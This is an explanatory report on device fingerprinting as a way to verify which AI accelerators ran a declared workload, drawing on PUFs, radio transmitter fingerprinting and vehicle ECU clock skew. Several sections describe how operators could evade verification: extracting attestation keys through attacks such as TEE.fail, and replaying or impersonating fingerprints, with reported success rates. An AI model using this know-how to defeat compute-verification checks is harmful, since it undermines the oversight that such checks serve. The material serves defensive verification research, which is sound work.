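# Device fingerprinting as a check on which AI accelerator ran a claimed workload

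## What a claimed compute run asserts, and what a fingerprint could show

A device fingerprint is a measurable pattern in the behaviour of one piece of hardware that distinguishes it from other units of the same model. Manufacturing variation gives two chips of the same design transistors that differ slightly in size and speed, and these differences show up in timing, power draw and the signals the hardware emits. Engineers already use such patterns to recognise radio transmitters and the small computers inside vehicles. Researchers now propose using them to recognise AI accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models.

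A government, a treaty body or a paying customer may want to know what the chips in a data centre have been doing, but the operator, who knows best, may have a reason to lie. The operator (some papers write "prover") runs the hardware and makes the claim about what it did. The verifier checks that claim without taking the operator's word for it.

### The parts of the claim

Suppose an operator declares that a cluster called Alder, with 10,000 accelerators in one building, trained a model called M in March. The sentence is short, but it contains at least four assertions:

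- The 10,000 accelerators exist, as distinct physical chips of the model that the operator names.
- They were in the cluster during March.
- They did the computation that produced M.
- No undeclared computation went on besides, either on these chips or on others that the operator left out.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar split in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by starting from the rules that a state might have to obey. They say a verifier has to check that declarations of how AI chips are used are accurate, that the declared models and data have the properties the rules require, that no large undeclared workloads run in known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. They warn that an operator who wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is least likely to catch them, so the whole scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Near-perfect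 recognition of chips would therefore add little if the check on what the chips ran were poor.

A device fingerprint can provide evidence about whether the chips exist and were present. If the verifier measured a chip at the factory and gets a matching measurement in March, the same chip probably produced both. Ten thousand matches against ten thousand different records also make it hard for the operator to count one chip twice. However, a match shows only that the chip responded at the moment of measurement. Placing it in a particular building requires a separate location check.

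A fingerprint gives no direct evidence about whether a chip trained M. A chip should have the same fingerprint whether it trained M or sat idle through March, because a fingerprint that changed with the workload couldn't be used to recognise the chip. Fingerprinting also doesn't help with chips that nobody has presented for measurement.

A fingerprint can support "compute accounting", which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes in three steps: a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Alder has 10,000 chips and March has 744 hours, so there are 7.44 million chip-hours to explain. Fingerprints can help confirm the number of chips, but not the registry entries. Scher and Thiergart accordingly treat locating chips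 and checking what known chips do as separate policy goals.

A class signature is coarser than a device fingerprint. It is common to all units of one hardware model, so it can identify the model but not the unit. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) derives one from tiny rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic. The paper states this limitation and accepts it because, under its assumptions, an operator who moves the work to another GPU of the same model does no harm. For the claim about Alder, such a signature could reveal that a cheaper chip was used in place of the declared one, but it would miss a swap between two identical products. A workload signature is a pattern in power draw or another physical signal that depends on what the chip is computing, so it gives evidence about the work rather than the chip's identity.

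### Stored keys and the case for doubting them

Many accelerators can already prove their identity through attestation, which doesn't rely on manufacturing quirks. An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity or state, signed with a secret key stored in the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes this process on NVIDIA's GPUs. The manufacturer fuses a unique secret into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its own firmware to derive another key, which it uses for attestation. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to a root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether they are all still valid. Only then does it fetch the attestation report, which identifies the GPU's firmware and driver.

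The same machinery can cover software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the hardware also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, so that a remote party can check what is running before relying on it. Baker and colleagues go further and sketch chips that would sign a certificate for each workload, recording that certain code and data produced a certain model. Such a certificate would address the training of M itself, which no device fingerprint can do alone. Fingerprints are useful mainly because the security of these features is not beyond doubt.

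A signature proves only that the signer had the key. The verifier infers from the key which chip signed, and that inference fails if a copy of the key exists outside that chip. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracts the private key can make the chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

Whether anyone could extract it depends on who is trying. Companies built these features largely so that cloud customers could keep their data from the cloud's owner, and the usual security assumptions reflect that. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large generative models, assumes an attacker who controls the host machine, but it trusts the GPU hardware and excludes physical attacks such as swapping GPUs. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank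 CNAS, states that commercial mechanisms of this kind are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. That omission is reasonable for a cloud customer, but in the claim about Alder the party under suspicion is the operator, who owns the building, can take months over the job, and may be a state.

Baker and colleagues give several reasons to expect that current chips would not hold up:

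- **Track record.** A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel itself reports 55 vulnerabilities, found in 2024 alone, in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware-based trust.
- **Design habits.** Hardware companies seldom ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and security often costs speed, which is what sells an AI chip.
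- **Surroundings.** The operator may control everything around the chip, and the verifier may not trust the companies that designed and made it.
- **Repair.** Makers can patch some firmware but usually cannot fix a flaw in finished silicon. One estimate that the report cites has NVIDIA shipping nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. At $30,000 each, replacing that many would cost $120 billion.

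Much of the evidence under the first heading comes from processors, phones and consoles, so it supports the worry about AI accelerators by analogy. A later attack, TEE.fail, is more directly relevant. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a cheap, simple attack that needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system kernel. An operator normally has both. According to SC Media, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used it to extract keys from Intel and AMD server processors, including attestation keys that could be used to breach NVIDIA's confidential computing on GPUs. Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. The attack breaks an arrangement that a remote verifier of GPU work would have relied on, although it does not copy a GPU's own fused identity, because the keys came from the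 processors beside the GPUs.

Baker and colleagues qualify this doubt. They note that phones have become much harder to break into than they were a decade ago, that cameras and inspections around the chips could expose tampering, and that existing features might turn out to be secure enough. Researchers who work on fingerprints also don't present them as stronger than a well-protected key. Alpay and Alpay (2026), who fingerprint rented GPUs by memory timing in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call attestation the stronger tool wherever the hardware offers it. Swift (2024), who studies fingerprinting computers through a web browser in *CPU-Auth*, concedes the same about dedicated security hardware and argues for fingerprints on cost and scale.

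The better argument for a fingerprint is that it would fail in a different way from a secret key. It has no stored number for an operator to copy out. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising each GPU by its physical behaviour, because someone with physical access might extract the keys. This approach requires showing that no other hardware or software can reproduce that behaviour in time.

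### From enrolment to a decision

Repeated physical measurements of the same device always differ slightly, so a fingerprint can't be checked for an exact match the way a key can. Every fingerprinting scheme therefore needs a rule for deciding when two measurements are close enough.

The rule is easiest to see in a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or procedure whose outputs depend on manufacturing variation and are meant to be infeasible to copy. *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (Garcia-Bosque, Díez-Señorans and colleagues, 2024) explains a common design built from ring oscillators. Each oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, so its output flips back and forth while it has power. The loops on a chip share one design, but each runs at a slightly different frequency. The circuit compares the loops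 in pairs and outputs one bit per pair, depending on which loop is faster. With 128 loops, each used once, the output is 64 bits long. Another chip of the same design gives a different 64 bits because its manufacturing variation is different.

The verifier first enrols each chip by taking a trusted measurement, then compares all later measurements against it. Tee and Happel propose doing this before the chips are sold. The timing matters because every later comparison depends on the enrolled record being genuine. Swift uses the example of a bank that enrols a customer's phone, and has to assume that the fraudster was absent when the bank took the first reading. If a verifier enrols chips that are already in the operator's racks, it records whatever the operator chose to plug in.

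At enrolment, the verifier records each chip's answers to many different inputs, because if there were only one answer, an operator could save it and send it again. The verifier later sends one of these inputs as a fresh, unpredictable challenge that the device must answer immediately. In Tee and Happel's scheme, the challenge is a number that sets the details of the measurement, and each number should give a different fingerprint on the same GPU.

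Next comes the distance between the new answer and the enrolled one. For strings of bits the usual choice is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ:

HD = Σ (xᵢ ⊕ x′ᵢ)

where xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the i-th bits of the two answers and ⊕ gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The strings 10110010 and 10100011 differ in two places out of eight, a distance of 2, or 25%. Other measurements call for other distances. Tee and Happel add up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. Swift compares timing series of unequal length, and uses a method that stretches one series to line up with the other.

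Garcia-Bosque and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distance. The within-device distance is the difference between two responses from one device to the same challenge. Ideally it would be zero, but in practice temperature and supply voltage increase it. The between-device distance is the difference between responses from two different devices. For a good PUF it is near 50%, about the same as between two random strings. A device can be recognized to the extent that the two ranges do not overlap.

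The verifier then sets a threshold and accepts any device whose distance is at or below it. The false-accept rate is how often the wrong device passes, and the false-reject rate is how often the right one fails. Raising the threshold lowers false rejects and raises false accepts.

Some invented numbers show how sharp the trade can be. Take the 64-bit answer, and assume that a wrong device matches each bit by coin toss while the right device gets each bit wrong 15% of the time. (Both assumptions treat the bits as independent, which real hardware need not respect.)

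| Threshold (differing bits allowed) | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | about 0.03% | about 0.2% |
| 12 | about 1 in 4 million | about 15% |

A verifier might want at most one false accept in a million and at most 1% false rejects, but with these numbers no threshold achieves both. The limit on false accepts requires a threshold of 13 or lower, and the limit on false rejects requires 17 or higher. *Secure Authentication in Wireless IoT* (2026), a study of PUFs in small networked devices, makes this a formal test. It computes the lowest threshold that satisfies the limit on false rejects and the highest that satisfies the limit on false accepts. If the lowest exceeds the highest, no threshold works and the scheme is broken. If several thresholds satisfy both limits, the study recommends the lowest, which is the strictest, since an honest device that fails can retry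 with a fresh challenge.

Longer answers reduce both error rates. With 128 bits and a threshold of 36, the invented example has a false-accept rate below one in a million and a lower false-reject rate than before. Allowing a second try nearly doubles a small false-accept rate, because a wrong device also gets two chances. It helps the right device only if whatever spoiled the first reading has gone away. A chip that failed because it was hot will probably fail again while it is still hot.

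Both rates usually come from comparing ordinary devices that resemble each other by chance. A low false-accept rate measured this way does not estimate how often deliberate imitation would succeed.

### One claimed identity or a whole register

The same fingerprint can be good enough for one job and hopeless for another, depending on how many records the verifier compares it with.

Suppose the false-accept rate is 0.03%, as in the first row of the table. The operator presents a chip and claims that it is number 48,211 in a register of enrolled chips. The verifier makes one comparison, and if the claim is false, the chip passes with a probability of 0.03%. Now suppose the chip comes with no claimed identity, and the verifier compares it with all 100,000 enrolled chips to find out which it is. The expected number of false matches is

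100,000 × 0.0003 = 30.

If the chip is in the register, the search returns its true record along with about 30 wrong ones. If the chip was never enrolled, the search still returns about 30 false matches, and the chance of getting none is below one in a trillion if the comparisons are independent. The same search against a register of four million chips, roughly the number in that estimate of NVIDIA's 2023 shipments, would return about 1,200 false matches.

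Swift turned to authentication first because deciding whether two readings come from the same device is easier than picking one device out of many. The claim about Alder poses the easier problem. The operator has declared which chips it has, so the verifier can test each chip against one record.

In a large audit, false rejects become a problem. At a false-reject rate of 0.2%, checking all 10,000 chips in Alder would produce about 20 false alarms even if every chip were genuine. The verifier would need a way to resolve these without dismissing them all or accusing an honest operator. A verifier would search a register when a chip's label is missing or suspect, such as when the chip turns up somewhere it should not be. The false-accept rate then has to be far smaller than one divided by the size of the register. At a rate of one in ten million, about one in a hundred searches of 100,000 records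 would produce a false match.

These sums also show why a headline accuracy figure can mislead. Many studies report how often the closest record in the register belongs to the right device. Tee and Happel report 98.8% from a single reading for their 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. But some record is always the closest, so a verifier who didn't also apply a threshold would match a chip that nobody had enrolled to whichever of the 24 it most resembled. Finding the nearest of 24 is also much easier than finding the nearest of 100,000, and Tee and Happel list scale among the things still to be tested.

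### Who takes the reading

All of this assumes that the verifier receives a true measurement. How safe that assumption is depends on the route the reading takes.

A software-read fingerprint comes from a program that runs on the operator's machine and usually measures how long certain operations take. It can still describe hardware, unlike an ordinary browser fingerprint, which describes software. Swift changed one browser fingerprint just by installing a font. Software-read fingerprints are attractive because nobody has to install anything physical. Tee and Happel favour this route because it could start immediately. Alpay and Alpay designed theirs for a customer who rents a GPU by the hour, has no special privileges on it, and may be cheated by the provider. Software can sometimes read power draw without a meter, and *The Finger in the Power* uses such readings to tell apart machines among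 291 desktops and servers.

The program runs under an operating system that the operator may control, and the reading reaches the verifier through the operator's network. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their method is not tamper-proof and suits cooperative hosts. A host can cut the power or decline to run the program, but the verifier can see that refusal, and Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a violation in its own right. A false reading that looks right is harder to deal with than a refusal because the verifier may not notice it.

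A verifier could instead use a sensor it owns. *DeMiCPU* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for laptops and phones, in which a separate magnetic sensor held near the processor sends protected readings to a trusted server. The researchers chose an external sensor because it does not rely on the device's operating system to report the measurement. Across 90 devices, the method averaged 99.1% for both precision (the share of its identifications that were right) and recall (the share of a device's readings that it recognised). Both averaged 98.6% for the 30 laptops with identical processors and operating systems.

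However, the magnetic signal changed with the processor's load, so the device had to run a set program that held the processor at full load for every reading. An outside sensor therefore removes the operator's software from the measurement, but still relies on the operator's machine to run the required program.

They also swapped the processors of two laptops of the same model, and each of the four combinations of laptop and processor gave a different signal. The pattern therefore belonged to the processor together with the circuits that supply its power, not to the chip alone. If accelerators behave the same way, replacing a failed power component could make an enrolled chip look like an unknown one, and a measurement of the bare chip at the factory would not match one taken on the finished board.

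Swift objects that sensors require physical access and special equipment, and that Cheng and colleagues tested theirs only in a laboratory. Swift's browser program gathered more than 50,000 readings from the open internet, but only 225 devices returned for the second reading that a same-device comparison needs, which reduces its advantage in scale. The objection is also much weaker in a data centre, where an agreement may grant inspectors access anyway.

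When a check relies on a sensor, the harder problem is that the operator has to trust the sensor too. Baker and colleagues warn that such a device could hide functions for spying or sabotage. They suggest simple, open designs that both sides have examined, limits on what the devices can transmit, and tamper-evident enclosures that the verifier inspects at random. They note that the sensors still have to be manufactured and installed.

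## Recognising radio transmitters by their hardware imperfections

Engineers have tried to recognise individual radio transmitters by their hardware since the 1960s, when military aircraft needed to tell friendly radars from enemy ones. Brik, Banerjee and colleagues (2008), in *Wireless Device Identification with Radiometric Signatures*, recount this history and note that it is unclear whether the early systems worked well enough for daily use. Mobile phone networks later adopted similar systems against fraud. In these cases the checker owns the receiver, so the transmitter's software plays no part in taking the reading.

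### Why two radios of one model differ

A radio sends data by altering a steady wave, the carrier. The transmitter's oscillator generates the carrier, and its circuit builds the outgoing wave from two copies of the carrier a quarter of a cycle apart, called the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components. The transmitter controls the height and timing of the combined wave by setting the strength of each component. A mixer puts the data onto the two components, and an amplifier boosts the result before it reaches the antenna.

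The errors are easiest to see on a graph with I on one axis and Q on the other. One common scheme uses four points at the corners of a square centred on zero, each standing for two bits. A perfect transmitter would hit the corners exactly. In a real one, the circuit may amplify I slightly more than Q, which stretches the square into a rectangle. The two components may also be slightly more or less than a quarter of a cycle apart, which makes the square lean. Both errors are forms of I/Q imbalance. A DC offset is a small constant signal that leaks into I or Q and shifts the figure away from zero.

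The amplifier adds nonlinearity. Near the top of its range, doubling the input no longer doubles the output, so the strongest parts of the signal come out weaker than they should, and their timing slips a little as well. Finally, an oscillator that runs slightly fast or slow makes the whole figure rotate. This last error is the carrier frequency offset. A carrier with nominal frequency f and offset Δf has the form

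s(t) = A cos(2π(f + Δf)t)

where A is the height of the wave and t is the time in seconds. Once a perfect receiver has removed the nominal frequency, the signal still turns through 360 × Δf × t degrees.

Take two Bluetooth radios of the same model on a channel at 2.406 GHz. Suppose that the first has an oscillator that runs 10 parts per million fast, and the second has one that runs 12 parts per million fast. Their offsets are

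2,406,000,000 × 0.000010 = 24,060 Hz

2,406,000,000 × 0.000012 = 28,872 Hz.

The first signal turns through about 87 degrees in 10 microseconds, and the second through about 104. Both radios would work normally, because receivers correct for errors of this size. Manufacturers could make the parts more precisely, but Brik and colleagues point out that this would greatly increase the price and that the Wi-Fi standard already requires devices to tolerate fairly wide variation.

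### From captured signal to decision

*Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps most recent systems follow. A receiver records the signal as a list of I and Q values, and software finds the start of a packet. Many systems then keep only a stretch that is the same in every packet, such as the preamble, a fixed pattern that helps receivers synchronise. Otherwise, a system might learn to distinguish messages instead of devices. The software also scales each signal to the same power, because a nearby transmitter would otherwise look different from a distant one.

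Many systems then cancel the carrier frequency offset. This discards information that could help identify the transmitter, but the offset drifts with temperature, and the survey recommends cancelling it, especially for cheap devices.

What remains goes into a neural network, either directly or after conversion into a chart of how the signal's energy is spread over frequency and time. The network has trained on labelled packets from every enrolled device. For a new packet it computes one number z for each of those devices, and converts the numbers into scores that add up to one:

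pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

where pₖ is the score of device k and the sum runs over all enrolled devices. The device with the highest score is the answer.

A closed-set classifier always names an enrolled device, even when the packet comes from a device that was never enrolled. Open-set systems can reject a packet, for instance when the highest score is too low or the signal is too far from every stored record. Reising, Tyler and colleagues avoid the forced choice in *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification* by testing only the claimed identity.

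Brik and colleagues built PARADIS before neural networks became the usual method for this task. It measured how far each Wi-Fi frame departed from the ideal in frequency, phase, magnitude and two other respects. In a testbed of 138 Wi-Fi cards at Rutgers University, it identified the right card more than 99% of the time, despite considerable interference from other radios. The researchers still advised against using it as the only check and recommended it as a second line of defence behind secret keys. If an intruder uses a stolen key from another card, the fingerprint won't match, and the administrator learns that the key has leaked. A verifier of AI chips could pair fingerprints with attestation in the same way.

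Accuracy in other studies varies widely with the setting. *Radio Transmitter Fingerprinting*, a 2008 paper on eight identical radios, reports 97% accuracy when the signal was a thousand times stronger than the noise and 66% when the two were equally strong. In newer work from the survey, one team recognised the 66 satellites of the Iridium communications network with over 80% accuracy.

The largest experiment in the survey involved up to 10,000 devices, but its data are unpublished, and most studies use no more than a few dozen. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many radios such a system could tell apart.

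### The receiver, the channel and the temperature

The survey writes the signal that a verifier ends up with roughly as

y = R(h ∗ F(x)) + n.

Here x is the ideal signal and F stands for the transmitter's imperfections, which the verifier wants to identify from the received signal y alone. The channel h is the path through the air, including echoes from walls and furniture, and the symbol ∗ means that these delayed copies of the signal are added together. R stands for the receiver's own imperfections and n for noise.

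The two Bluetooth radios illustrate the effect of R. A perfect receiver measures their offsets as 24,060 Hz and 28,872 Hz. A receiver whose own oscillator runs 2 parts per million fast measures the second radio at 28,872 − 4,812 = 24,060 Hz, which is the offset recorded for the first. If the same receiver takes every measurement, its errors do little harm because they are the same each time. In simulations that the survey cites, accuracy fell by up to 20% when the receivers used for enrolment and testing had different I/Q imbalances. The usual remedy is to enrol each device with many receivers, or to train the network to ignore differences between receivers.

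If each device stays in one place during enrolment, the network can score very well by learning the channel's echoes in that place. *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that high accuracy may reflect the surroundings, the receiver or the signal format, and does not by itself show why a fingerprint is reliable evidence of identity.

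*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reports an experiment with four transmitters of the same model, enrolled in an indoor laboratory at distances of up to 18 metres and with no direct line of sight to the receiver. The neural network reached 99.95% accuracy on its training data, but accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers tested the same devices later in the day and in a different place. In that test, the network identified device 4 as device 3 in 98.71% of cases. Such a consistent error is worse for a verifier than random confusion, because repeating the measurement doesn't correct it.

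A device's temperature can affect fingerprinting accuracy more than its location does. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy*, recorded 12 Bluetooth devices at three locations: 1.5 metres from the receiver, the same distance with metal in the way, and 7.5 metres away. The devices warmed from about 30°C to 56°C in the first five minutes after power-on. Moving them at a constant temperature lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, while a change in temperature lowered it much more.

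Their remedy is to have each device report its temperature in its packets so that the network can allow for it. In the hardest conditions, this improved accuracy by more than 60% over existing methods. It would suit a network whose devices can be trusted to report accurately, but in an audit the temperature reports would come from the equipment under suspicion.

These failures mostly concern networks that learn from raw signals. The underlying physical quantities can be steadier. *Replicating the Signature* (2026), a second paper by the same two researchers, estimated each device's frequency offset and DC offset directly after a six-minute warm-up. The estimates for 12 devices stayed distinct across two receivers, three channels, and both wired and wireless links. This is encouraging for recognition, but it also means that someone other than the verifier can measure the fingerprint.

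### Imitation

If someone records a transmitter and plays the recording back from another radio, the second radio's oscillator, mixer and amplifier add their own imperfections to those in the recording. The verifier receives a mixture that should match neither device. For many years this was the main reason to think radio fingerprints were hard to copy. Brik and colleagues listed PARADIS's features as unforgeable on similar grounds, arguing that building a card with another card's flaws would take too much money and effort. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) still states as fact that nobody can mimic a transmitter's fingerprint.

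Contrary evidence had existed for 15 years by then. Danev, Luecken and colleagues (2010) found that fingerprints taken from the data-carrying part of a signal and from the brief burst as a transmitter switches on were both open to impersonation, though the second kind was harder to reproduce. Gerdes, Mina and Daniels cite two studies that imitated the features used by PARADIS, with false-accept rates of 98% and 75%. In one of them, simple replay had a false-accept rate of 55%.

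In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) accept that an expensive laboratory signal generator can duplicate a fingerprint, but examine what an attacker could do with ordinary programmable radios against a system that authenticates Iridium satellites. They assumed the attacker was near the ground station and had no access to the fingerprinting model. Replaying a signal left traces of the attacker's radio, and the attacker could remove only some of them. Under good simulated reception, removing these traces raised the equal error rate (the error at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common) from 26% for plain replay to 40%, where 50% would be guesswork. Under poor reception, the rate barely changed.

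Even if the physical argument about replay is correct, it may give no protection when the classifier responds to something other than the hardware. In the 2025 laboratory study with four transmitters, an attacker with standard equipment and no access to the system replayed recorded signals, and the classifier accepted them as coming from an enrolled device 95.96% of the time. This result is less serious than it sounds, because a closed-set classifier has to assign every signal to an enrolled device.

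A second test in the same study is harder to dismiss. The researchers set the network to reject any signal whose top score was below 0.95, then sent it signals from an unenrolled radio that used the same format as the enrolled ones. The network rejected only about 21% of one type of signal and 5% of another. The researchers conclude that it had learned the surroundings and the signal pattern along with the hardware.

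Impersonating a specific device is harder, but two recent studies report high success rates. In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) assumed a helper with full knowledge of the verifier's classifier, and achieved a success rate of over 95% in simulation under most conditions. In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui assumed no access to the verifier's receiver or classifier. They succeeded more than 97% of the time with 12 enrolled Bluetooth devices when they fed the signals directly into the classifier.

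The researchers also transmitted the signals over the air, where impersonation succeeded less often as reception got worse. When they fed the signals in directly with 31 devices enrolled, impersonation succeeded between 39.6% and 50.3% of the time. This is still a serious failure, since random signals would succeed about 3% of the time. They attribute the lower success rate with more devices to crowding. As more devices enrol, more of them have similar imperfections, and the classifier confuses them more often. A larger register therefore makes it harder both to impersonate a particular device and to recognise honest ones.

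In the Bluetooth experiment, the classifier had to assign every signal to one of the enrolled devices, so the result doesn't show how often the same signals would pass a verifier that could reject them.

### Defences and how far researchers have tested them

An easy defence is to change the classifier's input. Albousayri and Hamdaoui tried their imitation on classifiers that used five different representations of the signal. Classifiers using raw I and Q values were the easiest to fool. The most resistant used the phase derivative, which records how quickly the signal's phase changes from one sample to the next. *Bluetooth Fingerprint Identification Under Domain Shift Through Transient Phase Derivative* (2025) had introduced this approach for recognising devices under changed conditions, and it was also the most accurate of the five at that task. So a verifier need not always give up accuracy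 to gain resistance. However, the test covered only 12 devices and one imitation method, which Albousayri and Hamdaoui had not tailored to the phase derivative.

Reising and colleagues tested one-to-one checking on eight commercial Wi-Fi devices, assuming an adversary with programmable radios and off-the-shelf machine learning. After they added a filter that brings out the known preamble, the system confirmed each genuine device at least 90% of the time and rejected the other enrolled devices at least 97% of the time. It also rejected 45 of the 48 mimicry attacks at least 93% of the time, and the other three less often. These results are good for a noisy signal, but a false-reject rate of up to 10% would be too high for a large audit.

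A verifier can also train a detector on examples of imitation. Smailes and colleagues trained one that had an equal error rate of 0.4% against replays from unseen radios of the same model as those in its training data. On a separate collection of replays made with a different model of radio, its error rate was 15.9%, compared with 7.7% for the original fingerprinting system, which had not been trained to detect attacks. The detector had apparently learned more about one model of radio than about replay in general.

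Other proposals have less evidence behind them or cover only part of the problem. *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels* (Yang, Camtepe and colleagues, 2024) proposes a countermeasure that uses the classifier's output scores and needs no secret key. The plain score threshold in the laboratory study used the same kind of information and did badly, so the countermeasure needs testing against outsiders in a changed environment. *Leveraging Angle of Arrival Estimation Against Impersonation Attacks in Physical Layer Authentication* (Pham, Senigagliesi and colleagues, 2026) studies a signal's direction of arrival as a further check. Direction can expose an imitator in the wrong place but cannot tell apart two devices in the same place.

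Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend unpredictable challenges and freshness checks, but their paper sets out a framework and reports no experiment. They also ask researchers to distinguish between types of impostor, because a replayed recording, a device of the same model and an attacker who can see the verifier's decisions pose different levels of risk. Few of the success rates above are comparable, because each applies to one assumed attacker and one kind of classifier.

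### What carries over to a chip in a data centre

Manufacturing variation is the source of the fingerprint in accelerators, as it is in radio transmitters, and both have the problem of separating the fingerprint from everything else in the measurement. For a chip, the channel would be the circuit board and power wiring between the chip and the sensor, and the receiver would be the sensor. A fingerprinting system for accelerators would need the same tests that exposed the weak radio systems, on a different day, with a different sensor, at a different temperature and with unenrolled devices.

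Some of this is easier in a data centre. Accelerators stay in their racks, so a verifier could fix a sensor in place and keep the channel nearly constant, which is impossible with a phone. The verifier could also measure the temperature with its own instrument. But a chip moved to another server gets a new channel, much as the swapped laptop processors did.

The success rates for imitating radio transmitters don't apply to accelerators. They come from programmable radios, which are built to send almost any waveform within their range, and a radio verifier checks only the waveform it receives. Experiments on accelerators are needed to find out whether anything comparable exists for them.

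Radio transmitters differ from accelerators most in the signal they emit. A Wi-Fi or Bluetooth packet begins with a pattern that the standard fixes, sent at a power meant to reach a receiver. A device must send that pattern to use the network, so a verifier within range can compare the same signal across devices without asking for anything. An accelerator makes no such transmission, and its supply current and magnetic field are only by-products of its operation, so the verifier would have to get every chip to run the same program, as Cheng and colleagues did with laptops.

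## Recognising vehicle controllers by clock and voltage

A modern vehicle has 70 to 100 electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each control a function such as braking or steering, according to *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 systems for detecting intruders on vehicle networks. ECUs constantly send messages in a standard format, as radios do, but over a wire. The path from sender to sensor therefore stays almost the same, and anyone who taps the wire can compare thousands of transmissions without requesting any.

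### A bus with no sender's address

ECUs mostly exchange messages over a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a pair of shared wires that Bosch designed in the 1980s. Faster alternatives exist, but Liu and colleagues report that CAN is still the mainstream network in commercial vehicles. Each message reaches every ECU and carries at most eight bytes of data. An identifier in front of the data gives its meaning and priority (0x20 might mean wheel speeds, for instance), but the message has no field for the sender.

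Normally only one ECU sends a given identifier, so a receiver can treat the identifier as a claim about the sender. The protocol does not check that claim, and an attacker who fully controls one ECU can make it send any identifier. *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (Cho and Shin, 2016) focuses mainly on the masquerade, in which the genuine sender falls silent and another ECU sends its messages at the usual rate. A monitor that only counts messages would not detect this. Researchers who remotely stopped a Jeep Cherokee on a highway needed a masquerade to control its brakes, and their work led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

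The usual remedy would be to add a cryptographic code to each message, but eight bytes leave little room for one, and ECUs have to react immediately with little spare processing power. The code also gives no protection once an attacker fully controls an ECU and can read its key. Popa, Groza and colleagues, who collected a large set of ECU voltage recordings called ECUPrint, add that attackers can sometimes extract keys from physical traces such as power use. They describe fingerprints as an extra layer of protection alongside cryptography.

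### Clock skew

An ECU decides when to send its regular messages by counting the ticks of its own quartz crystal, and CAN has no mechanism for synchronising these clocks. A clock's offset is the difference between the time it shows and the true time. Its skew is the rate at which the offset grows, usually in parts per million. For a clock with constant skew S, the offset after t seconds is

O(t) = S × t + noise.

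At 100 parts per million, the offset reaches 1 millisecond after 10 seconds (0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 seconds). After a single 20-millisecond interval it is only 2 microseconds, which is easily lost among small delays on the bus and rounding in the receiver's timekeeping. A fingerprinting system therefore has to accumulate the offset over many messages.

Earlier work measured the clock skew of internet devices from the time stamps in their packets. CAN messages have no time stamps, but most are periodic. Cho and Shin's clock-based intrusion detection system (CIDS) compares the arrival times of these periodic messages with the clock of the ECU it runs on.

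CIDS takes 20 messages with the same identifier and predicts when each should arrive, using the average interval from the previous batch. It averages the differences between prediction and arrival, and adds the size of that average to a running total. It then fits a straight line to the totals:

O_acc[k] = S[k] × t[k] + e[k]

where k is the number of the batch, O_acc the running total, t the elapsed time, S the slope that serves as the fingerprint, and e the error left over. The fitting method, recursive least squares, corrects the slope after each batch without going back over the old data.

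While the same ECU keeps sending, the errors scatter around zero. If another ECU takes over the identifier, the total grows at a different rate and the errors lean to one side. CIDS detects this change with a cumulative sum:

L ← max(0, L + (e − μ)/σ − κ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of past errors and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. A second sum does the same for shifts in the negative direction, and CIDS raises an alarm when either sum exceeds 5. Cho and Shin used κ = 5 in their experiments. An error seven standard deviations above the mean then adds 2 to the sum, so three in a row bring it to 6 and set off the alarm, while a single one disappears after the next ordinary batch. CIDS updates μ and σ only from errors within three standard deviations of the mean, to keep an attacker's messages from becoming part of the reference.

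In a 2013 Honda Accord, Cho and Shin measured clock skews of 78.4, 95.8, 199.8 and 265.7 parts per million for four electronic control units (ECUs), and different messages from the same ECU gave the same value. Two ECUs in a Toyota Camry were harder to separate, at 334.1 and 345.3 parts per million. Momentary timing disturbances in an ECU affect all its messages together, so for such pairs Cho and Shin also tested whether the timing offsets of two messages were correlated. The correlation was 0.99 for two messages from one of the Camry ECUs and 0.03 for messages from the two different ECUs.

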